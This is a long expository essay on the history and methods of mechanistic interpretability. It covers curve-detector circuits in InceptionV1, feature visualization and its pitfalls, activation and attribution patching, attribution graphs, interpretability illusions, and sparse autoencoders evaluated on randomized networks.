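Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the new programme at OpenAI two years later. They made three claims about neural networks:

- Networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons. A feature typically responds to something that a person can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
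- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these circuits rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

"Zoom In" called its claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The essay's own last claim had only anecdotal support, from a few simple features found in several vision networks. The word "mechanistic" appears inconspicuously in the author credits, according to which Olah began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018.

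Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described as a science without a paradigm, because researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the randomization tests, who doubted that the field had the right definitions. They had also noticed that some interpretability researchers worried that others didn't take them seriously.

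Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks and others by user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, but a circuit can be small enough to allow them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

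Like the circuits researchers, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked for falsifiable claims, but they criticised research on single neurons. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone studying neurons had met that standard.

### What was supposed to be different

A saliency map ranks inputs by their importance to a network's output, whereas a circuit is meant to describe how the network computes that output. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the same series, compares a network to a compiled program, with the weights as its machine instructions. In this comparison, reverse engineering the network means recovering something like readable source code.

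One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that the team studied most, responds to cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. A simplified version, with invented weights, might compute

z = 2 × (window at top) + 2 × (wheels at bottom) − 2 × (window at bottom) − 2 × (wheels at top) − 3

and then apply a ReLU. Each term in brackets is 1 if the part is there and 0 if it isn't.

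| Image | z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 1 | 1 |
| Window at top, no wheels | −1 | 0 |
| Wheels at bottom, no window | −1 | 0 |
| Upside-down car | −7 | 0 |

Input×gradient gives the window and the wheels of the upright car a score of 2 each. A reader can tell from the neuron's formula, but not from these scores, that the neuron would not activate if the car were upside down.

Someone can then check this prediction by showing the network an upside-down car, which is what Olah and colleagues meant by falsifiable. They acknowledged that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but hoped that researchers could eventually build the broader statements out of the narrower ones.

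Researchers can also test a circuit by changing it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of conference slides, Olah (2020) asked how the team could know that it wasn't fooling itself. One answer was that removing a neuron that responds to an animal's head and neck facing right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides report this in one sentence, without an error rate. The result would be more convincing with error rates for animals facing right and animals facing left.

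Morcos and others had already intervened on networks by switching off neurons. But removing the head detector tests the more specific prediction that the network will make one kind of mistake and not others.

The team also reported features nobody had thought to look for. Some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. The researchers were puzzled at first, but later decided that these neurons help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The discovery is some evidence against the suspicion that people who study neurons find only what they expect, although the explanation came afterward.

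### Ten neurons that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose to study curves to persuade sceptics. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or cars. Curves lie between the two. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels.

Ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 each respond most strongly to curves at a different angle. Cammarata and colleagues claimed that these neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them. They also claimed that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, have no other significant function, and together cover every orientation.

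Their first evidence was feature visualization, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make a neuron fire more strongly. It always produced curves for these neurons, even when the researchers also optimized for varied images.

For one neuron, 3b:379, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. His categories were curves at roughly the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at least 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. His labels matched the activations well at the extremes. Images that strongly excited the neuron contained the right kind of curve, and those that most strongly inhibited it contained curves facing other ways.

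The weak activations were harder to interpret. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that Cammarata's labels would count as curves make it fire weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They left out the usual graph of precision and recall because recall, the share of all curves that make the neuron fire, would have depended mostly on the labelling errors.

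They instead weighted each activation level by its size:

contribution of level a = a × P(a)

where P(a) is how often that level occurs. If an activation of 10 occurs in 9% of cases and one of 300 in 1%, the first contributes 0.9 to the average and the second contributes 3. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity.

That leaves 45% for images in which a person had not seen the right kind of curve. To find out what had activated the neuron in these images, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights into the neuron and turned the result into a picture. For a single linear step, this is exactly input×gradient, so they were using attribution in the one place where *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had found it safe. Many of the pictures contained faint curves, and the researchers concluded that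 the neuron had detected curves the human labeller had missed.

The argument is weakest where the labels and the neuron disagreed, because the researchers settled those cases with pictures made from the neuron's own inputs. Those inputs include simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, so the pictures would tend to contain curves anyway. Having several other people relabel the same images would have been a better check.

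The experiments with rotated and drawn images don't have this problem. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next angle began to fire. The ten neurons left a few gaps, which other neurons that respond to two angles help fill. Drawn curves activated the neurons even more strongly than photographs did, up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference.

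The researchers also drew sharp angles to test whether the neurons responded to any line with the right orientation. The neurons responded when one arm of the angle lined up with the preferred curve, but they responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. Tiny changes in a drawn curve could still shift an activation by several standard deviations. Ghorbani and colleagues had found a similar fragility in saliency maps, but this experiment correctly revealed fragility in the network itself.

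### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

These experiments show what the neurons respond to, and the team read the weights to find out how they do it. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each later one. When the two are tuned to similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with zero or small negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore fires when the simple detectors detect short pieces of curve in the right places and at the right angles. Pieces that face the opposite way inhibit it. For a later neuron tuned to a different angle, the pattern of weights rotates too.

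In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account by building their own version without copying the trained weights. According to Olah's slides, a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial network has about 50,000 parameters. Its edge filters feed line detectors, the line detectors feed simple curve detectors, and both kinds of detector feed the final ones.

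The researchers then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons. The activations of the artificial neurons approximated those of the natural ones over a range of radii and angles. This result is impressive because a vague or mostly wrong idea of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

The artificial neurons' responses to drawn curves are stronger evidence that the algorithm can detect curves than that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm. Olah and colleagues had already mentioned many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Drawn curves are also an easy test, and the artificial neurons handle varied colours and textures less well than the originals, so the account omits some of what the network does to process real photographs. A stricter test would replace InceptionV1's natural neurons with the artificial ones and measure how much classification accuracy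 falls, with random weights as a control.

### Could a saliency map have passed?

Suppose someone had made saliency maps for neuron 3b:379 instead of studying its circuit. The answers below for saliency maps are based on what such a map contains, not on an experiment.

| Test | Saliency map for the neuron | Account of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the curve in a photograph that excites the neuron | Probably, but an edge detector might too | Yes |
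| Predict the response to a newly drawn curve | No, except after a tiny change to the same image | Approximately |
| Predict which neuron responds after a rotation | No | Yes |
| Build a working replacement | No | Yes, for drawn curves |

A saliency map made with guided backpropagation could easily pass the first test merely because the method tends to redraw whatever edges are in the image, and a curve is an edge. The other tests involve images that the map doesn't cover.

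A careful person could have looked at many saliency maps, guessed that the neuron responds to curves at a certain angle, and confirmed the guess with drawings, whatever the quality of the maps. Part of the difference therefore lay in how the circuits researchers worked. They stated a general claim and tried to disprove it, which saliency researchers could also have done, and sometimes did. But nobody could build the hand-built replacement for the neuron from a ranking of pixels.

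The comparison is also rather unfair to saliency maps, which are meant to explain a network's final decision and take only seconds to compute for any image. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, and their findings wouldn't help a doctor understand why a network had diagnosed pneumonia.

The circuits researchers had also picked a favourable case. By Olah's count in 2020, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and he wrote that no human understood any non-trivial network completely. The 2018 article had used the same network, under the name GoogLeNet, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. The team also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, so these are unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but that is little evidence about the thousands of other neurons.

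### Pictures as variable names

Articles on circuits are full of feature visualizations, which, like saliency maps, are persuasive pictures. When an audience member questioned Olah during his 2023 talk, he replied that the visualizations were only "variable names". In this comparison, the weights are the program, and a picture of a dog's head is a name for a neuron that is easier to remember than 4b:409. He had used the same comparison in his 2020 slides.

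This reply is enough only for pictures used as labels, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues had also used them as evidence. They argued that a visualization establishes a causal link, because the procedure adds everything in the picture to make the neuron fire. They called a visualization combined with photographs that strongly activate the neuron "already quite a strong argument". By 2023 Olah was more cautious and said that the pictures provide some evidence, but not decisive evidence.

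The names also affect how people read the weights. A positive weight between two numbered neurons means very little until someone names both, and then it can be read as "a dog's head excites the detector for a head with a neck." If either name is wrong, that sentence describes a calculation the network doesn't perform, even though it is readable. Olah answered that researchers can check each name by examining the neurons that feed into the named one, going back to the pixels if necessary, though he admitted that this is a lot of work. The team did it for the curve detectors, but it becomes much harder for neurons in deeper layers.

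The causal link is also weaker than it sounds, because a visualization shows something that makes a neuron fire strongly, which may not be what makes it fire in ordinary photographs. Cammarata and colleagues raised this possibility, and it was one reason they sorted photographs by hand.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They built circuits that made feature visualizations show arbitrary pictures while the network behaved normally on natural images. In a simplified version, d(x) is 1 for images that look like the product of feature visualization and 0 for photographs, and the neuron computes

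activation = (1 − d(x)) × p(x) + d(x) × q(x)

The neuron computes p on photographs, where it might respond to dogs. If q responds to flowers and can reach higher values than p, the search for the strongest activation will produce a picture of flowers. Someone who trusted that picture would mislabel the neuron.

This trick requires tampering with the network, but Geirhos and colleagues found that even ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. They also proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small class of functions. Two of the researchers, Blair Bilodeau and Been Kim, had worked on the impossibility theorem for feature attributions.

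These results are a good reason not to name a neuron from its visualization alone. They cast less doubt on the curve detectors, because photographs, drawings and weights all support the same conclusion as the visualizations.

Neurons with several meanings are a bigger problem, because they make weights hard to read even when the neurons are named accurately. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected only cars, but the next layer spread its signal across neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. In 2023 Olah said that the success of mechanistic interpretability might depend on solving superposition,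 since otherwise nobody could rule out undiscovered behaviours in a network. Largely to deal with this problem, researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many separate directions.

### New in vision, familiar in language

Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that circuits research was a departure for computer vision, where interpretability in 2020 mostly meant saliency maps. But language researchers had been studying networks' internals since at least 2016. They looked for grammatical information in activations, traced behaviour to single neurons, and often altered the networks to check their findings.

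The circuits researchers, by then partly at Anthropic, turned from image models to language models in 2021. That year, Elhage and co-authors gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability and compared the work to turning compiled code back into source code. The team soon explained how pairs of attention heads (components that move information between words) can continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after ABABA. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this an advance because earlier work had mostly described heads one at a time, but they see the team's goals and methods as a direct continuation of what language researchers were already doing.

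The two groups often didn't know each other's work. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic researchers published on blogs and internet forums, and many had entered the field because they worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained that a mechanistic paper ignored about five years of research. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching (replacing an internal activation with its value from another run) to a 2022 paper, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In his guide to the field, he also counted the technique as mechanistic but not the 2022 paper.

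Saphra and Wiegreffe come from language interpretability and have an interest in showing that their field did such work first, but the publication dates support them. Their history also fits Olah's account of the name, because the contrast was informative to the colleagues he wanted to persuade.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" became less informative as it spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, any study of a network's internals, the work of one community, and interpretability in general. Even the original contrast with saliency methods has blurred, since mechanistic researchers have taken up gradient-based attribution themselves.

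## Gradient attribution inside mechanistic interpretability, 2023–2026

Mechanistic researchers took up gradients mainly to save computing time. Activation patching, one of their standard experiments, needs a separate run of the network for every component it tests, and a large language model can have billions of components. Gradients can estimate the results for all components at once. The estimate has nearly the same formula as input×gradient, which had done poorly in tests on images. But here researchers can check the estimate by running the experiment itself.

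### Activation patching step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains activation patching with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The "corrupted" prompt has Mary giving the bag, so the answer becomes "John". The output measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The experiment then has four steps:

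1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with the saved clean value.
3. Let the rest of the run continue and record how far the output measure moves towards its clean value.
4. Repeat this for every activation of interest.

Nanda first patched the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs at each token's position. In the early layers, the information about who gives the bag was at the second mention of that name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment shows where this information travels but not what the model does with it. The model might detect the repeated name first and pass that fact on, or pass the name on and detect the repetition later.

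Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted values into the clean run. The two directions answer different questions. Suppose two components A and B are both active in the clean run and both inactive in the corrupted one:

| The correct answer needs | One clean value in the corrupted run | One corrupted value in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Nothing changes | The model loses the answer |
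| Either A or B | The model recovers the answer | Nothing changes |

Patching in the first direction finds components that are sufficient by themselves, and patching in the second finds components that the model can't do without, but either can miss some. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found many variants in the literature and little consensus on how to choose among them.

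### Estimating the result with a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in the same post, replaces step 3 with an estimate. If a is an activation and m is the output measure, then

estimated change in m = (patched value of a − current value of a) × ∂m/∂a

Attribution patching takes the gradient from the current run. If the activation is a vector, the method adds up the products for its entries. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch between two prompts. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each attention head at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimated that attribution patching was about 30,000 times faster.

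If the patched value is zero, the formula becomes −a × ∂m/∂a. This is input×gradient with the sign reversed, because it predicts the effect of removing the activation. Any other patched value serves as a baseline. Nanda also tried a version without a second prompt, which applied input×gradient to attention weights by multiplying each weight by its gradient. He called it "pretty janky" but insightful.

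Using the formula inside networks wasn't new either. Olah and others had scored hidden units by activation times gradient in 2018, and Nanda cites that work. Researchers had also used similar formulas since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to prune. Nanda began the project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to the team there, including Olah. Olah therefore helped bring back the mathematics of saliency maps, though he had introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" to get away from them.

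Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers could rank components by the estimate and then test the top few with exact patching. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were accurate for the outputs of attention heads but inaccurate for the whole residual stream and for the first multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each position separately. This makes sense because a linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change.

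### Saturation and cancellation

Even a single activation can defeat the estimate. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), and that a is 3 in one run and 0 in the other:

| Current value | Patched value | True change | Gradient at current value | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | +1 | 1 | +3 |

This is the saturation problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve for pixels. They would also give the correct answer here, but each component would need several runs along its own path, so exact patching would take less compute.

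The two errors in the table have different consequences. An estimate of +3 puts the component near the top of the list, where an exact patch shows that its true effect is 1, but an estimate of 0 puts it at the bottom, where nobody checks it.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*AtP*, 2024) therefore looked mainly for false negatives, components with a large true effect but a small estimated one. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the clean prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and the corrupted prompt did the same for Beijing. They measured the true effects by patching components exactly, then compared the true ranking of components with the estimated one.

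Many of the false negatives were queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to decide which tokens to attend to. The head turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 8 in the current run and 0 in the patch, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 8, with a slope of 0.000335. The estimated change is therefore −8 × 0.000335, or about −0.0027, which is too small by a factor of about 186.

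Kramár and colleagues corrected this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the full change of −0.5 in the attention weight, which the method then multiplies by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

This result qualifies Nanda's claim that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, because saturated attention is no obstacle to activation patching, which is exact. Nanda had found good estimates for queries and keys, but only on one task in a much smaller model.

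The other source of false negatives was cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is +0.1.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

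corrected score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σₗ |estimate with layer l blocked|, for a model with L layers

If the example comes from a model with 21 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 10. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other 19 leaves 0.1. The corrected score is (10 + 1.9)/20, or about 0.6. This is still wrong, but it is about six times the original estimate, so the component is more likely to get an exact check.

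The evidence for cancellation is thinner than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst false negatives among neurons that the correction had fixed. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation could not explain it. The correction needs an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to be specific to one prompt pair.

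Both versions of attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, such as patching blocks or random subsets of components. They did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of ordinary text. But Kramár and colleagues evaluated only how well the methods ranked components, and did not report how close the estimated effect sizes came to the true ones. On the task with the two names, the corrected method also did notably worse when they patched clean values into the corrupted run, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

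They added a check for effects that the gradient still missed. After setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates, they patched random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with the average effect of subsets that didn't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any missed effect. The check is practical even in large models, where patching every component is impractical. With a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each position separately.

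### How much the exact target settles

The main advantage of attribution patching over saliency maps is that researchers can check its estimates by experiment. When SmoothGrad's inventors saw specks in a gradient map, they couldn't tell whether the method or the network was responsible. If attribution patching gives a component a surprising score, a researcher can patch that component to see whether the score is accurate.

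In principle, researchers could have checked some pixel maps in the same way. Input×gradient estimates how a class score would change if a pixel were set to zero, and researchers can test that estimate by setting the pixel to zero and running the network again. But zero was often an arbitrary colour, the altered image looked unnatural, and most users wanted to know how much a pixel "mattered", not what setting it to zero would do. A patched activation at least comes from a real run on a similar text, although the combination can still be unnatural because the model may never produce that activation alongside the surrounding ones.

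The exact experiment also doesn't show whether a component matters in general, because its result depends on the direction of the patch, the second prompt and the output measure. For example, Nanda warned that using the probability of the correct answer can make an important component look negligible, because probabilities depend exponentially on logits. A component that responds to only one name can also have a small average effect over many names.

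Backup components are a harder case. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads take over when another head stops working, so an exact patch of the first head may show little effect. Attribution patching can give that head a high score because its linear approximation misses the later compensation. The high score is an error relative to the exact patch, but Nanda regarded it as partly an advantage, since the first head normally performs the function. A researcher studying the model's behavior on an ordinary run might prefer the high score.

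An approximation can also outperform the exact method, but only if the standard is something other than matching the exact effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to the connections between components and removed the least important ones. They report that the remaining circuits were better than those from all existing automated methods, which used exact activation patching. Kramár and colleagues explain that Syed, Rager and Conmy compared their results with circuits that people had already identified by hand, so human judgement was part of the standard.

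All of this assumes that researchers run the exact check, which Kramár and colleagues say they may skip if false positives aren't a concern. Without it, they have only a list of input×gradient scores for hidden units, which has much the same weaknesses as a saliency map. The list is less likely to mislead people by outlining a recognizable object, such as a bird, but a plausible list of attention heads can also be persuasive.

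### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs deal with the gradient's errors by replacing parts of the model so that attribution becomes exact. In *Circuit Tracing*, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, only a few of which are active at once, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Individual features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons.

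The method then builds a simplified copy of the model for a single prompt. According to rakaar's summary in *Paper of the Day*, the copy freezes the attention patterns, and the denominators that rescale activations between layers, at their values from the original run. Each feature then affects later features linearly. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, so multiplying it by a feature's activation gives that feature's exact contribution within the copy. The circuits researchers had argued in 2018 that attribution was safe across a single linear step, and freezing the nonlinear parts turns a much longer path into such a step.

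The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, and whatever it misses goes into the graph as an error node. Suppose an MLP adds 3.0 to the residual stream in some direction, and two transcoder features account for 1.5 and 0.9 of it. The remaining 0.6 is error. If each unit in that direction adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", the graph looks like this:

| Source | Amount | Contribution to the logit |
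|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Error node | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The contributions add up correctly, but a fifth of the total comes from a node nobody can interpret. The full graph links input tokens, features, error nodes and output logits in the same way. Like a saliency map, it describes one input, but it also shows intermediate steps.

Freezing attention leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another, and it can also make predictions wrong. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and a head passes it on with an attention weight of 0.8, giving 0.8. The frozen copy predicts that halving the feature will halve the result to 0.4. But if the feature is also what attracts the head's attention, halving it in the real model might lower the weight to 0.2, and the result would be 0.1.

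Researchers can test such predictions by intervening on the model's features. An open-source package that builds these graphs lets users set features to any value and see how the model's output changes, according to its page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. If the graph indicates that a feature representing Texas leads the model to answer "Austin", suppressing that feature should make "Austin" less likely.

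Testing an attribution graph by intervention is more demanding than looking at a picture, but less direct than the check for attribution patching, where the estimate and the experiment concern the same activation in the same network. An attribution graph is exact only for the simplified copy of the network, so the intervention tests whether the copy predicts the original. If the prediction fails, the transcoder might have misrepresented an MLP, the attention might have shifted, or the pruned graph might have left out a path. A successful prediction supports the link being tested but is little evidence about the others. Smoothed saliency maps had the same difficulty because they also described a modified network.

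Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues partly filled the gap left by frozen attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs.

### What "mechanistic" came to include

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Nanda's post and the work of Kramár and colleagues as their two examples of gradient attribution in mechanistic research. They also point to mechanistic papers that present attention patterns as saliency maps over the input text, though causal experiments support these maps more often than before.

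Some researchers instead proposed reserving the term for explanations that trace a complete causal path from a model's input through its internal representations to its output. Few others adopted this definition, which would exclude most of the early mechanistic work. It would exclude even the account of how attention heads continue a repeated sequence, because that account doesn't explain how the model recognises the repetition. The broader label also had practical advantages because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe half jokingly, students need advisors and funders need people to fund.

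By 2026 a major survey of the field had adopted the broad use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The survey covers circuits and sparse autoencoders, but also probes, explanations of activations in ordinary language, changes during training, and the influence of particular training examples, which some methods estimate with gradients. It also counts work from before the term existed as part of the field's history, including Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations, which came from the same paper as the grey-square test for photographs.

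Barez and colleagues still list input attribution and saliency methods separately from mechanistic ones. They draw the line by whether a method scores a model's inputs or examines its internals, so the same gradient formula can fall on either side. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name alone whether anyone has tested a claim by intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims and cite other recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. Leavitt and Morcos had asked for much the same in 2020.

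## Mechanistic methods tested on random networks, 2021–2026

Mechanistic methods have also produced convincing results in networks that had learned nothing. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers tried them on random directions inside a language model, on networks with random weights, and on networks so small that researchers could list thousands of rival explanations. Several methods did about as well on the controls as on trained networks. People disagree about whether this discredits the explanations or only the scores used to judge them.

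### One neuron with three meanings

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A researcher who had only one of these collections could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

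Bolukbasi and colleagues then compared neurons with random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of the layer's 768 neurons. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn. They judged top-ranked sets for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 randomly drawn sets.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
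|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

Patterns in the sentences that most activate a neuron are therefore little evidence that the neuron has a special role, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces equally clear patterns. BERT represents similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Different collections of sentences occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so a direction's apparent meaning changes from one collection to the next.

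BERT was fully trained, so these clusters do reflect something it learned. Some directions also kept part of their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. In 5.9% of pairs, the word's frequency moved in the same direction in both collections, about twice the 3.1% expected if the trends in the two were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing any interpretation on several data sets.

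### A patch that takes another route

Interventions can also mislead, although they seem safer than lists of top sentences because they change the network and measure what happens. One version, subspace patching, replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, and researchers can search for the direction that has the effect they want. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and co-authors described how such a patch can change the output as predicted through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

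A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. For input x, let the neurons be h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and the information always travels through h₃. The first neuron has no connection to the output, and the second is permanently silent. Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines those two:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
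|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch changes the output to exactly what it would be for input 5, but it does so by switching on h₂, which is zero in every ordinary run, and it leaves the real pathway unchanged. The matching output is therefore not good evidence that the direction is where the network stores x.

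Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated distributed alignment search. Some members of Wu and Geiger's team had developed this method, so they had a stake in the answer, but the team also credited the criticism with advancing the field.

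Part of the reply was that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the network. The patched direction in the example lets them do both, but anyone who uses it to learn how the network computes x will get the wrong answer. One warning sign is that the patch gives h₂ a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Sparse autoencoders were the most prominent mechanistic method of the mid-2020s, and their results are much harder to check by hand. An autoencoder approximates a model's activation vector x as a sum of learned directions dⱼ:

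x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each direction is a feature, and only a few of the coefficients zⱼ are non-zero for any one input. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe and score them:

1. Collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly.
2. Ask the language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Highlight words in other passages, correctly in some and incorrectly in others.
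4. Ask the language model to use the description to tell which highlights are correct.

The resulting auto-interpretability score is about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores differ between trained models and models with random weights. They cited the 2018 randomization tests as precedent.

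They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on activations from each of these versions:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training began.
- The trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of the original weight matrix.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
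- A control with trained weights in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at once. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomized versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were often similar too. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave broadly similar results. A very small autoencoder was clearly worse at reconstruction but had about the same interpretability score.

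In one randomized model, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The language model used to describe the features described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature responded to "Christian", whether the text was about Christian leaders or Hans Christian Andersen. Both features responded consistently, but only to a token, and the descriptions made them sound more sophisticated than that.

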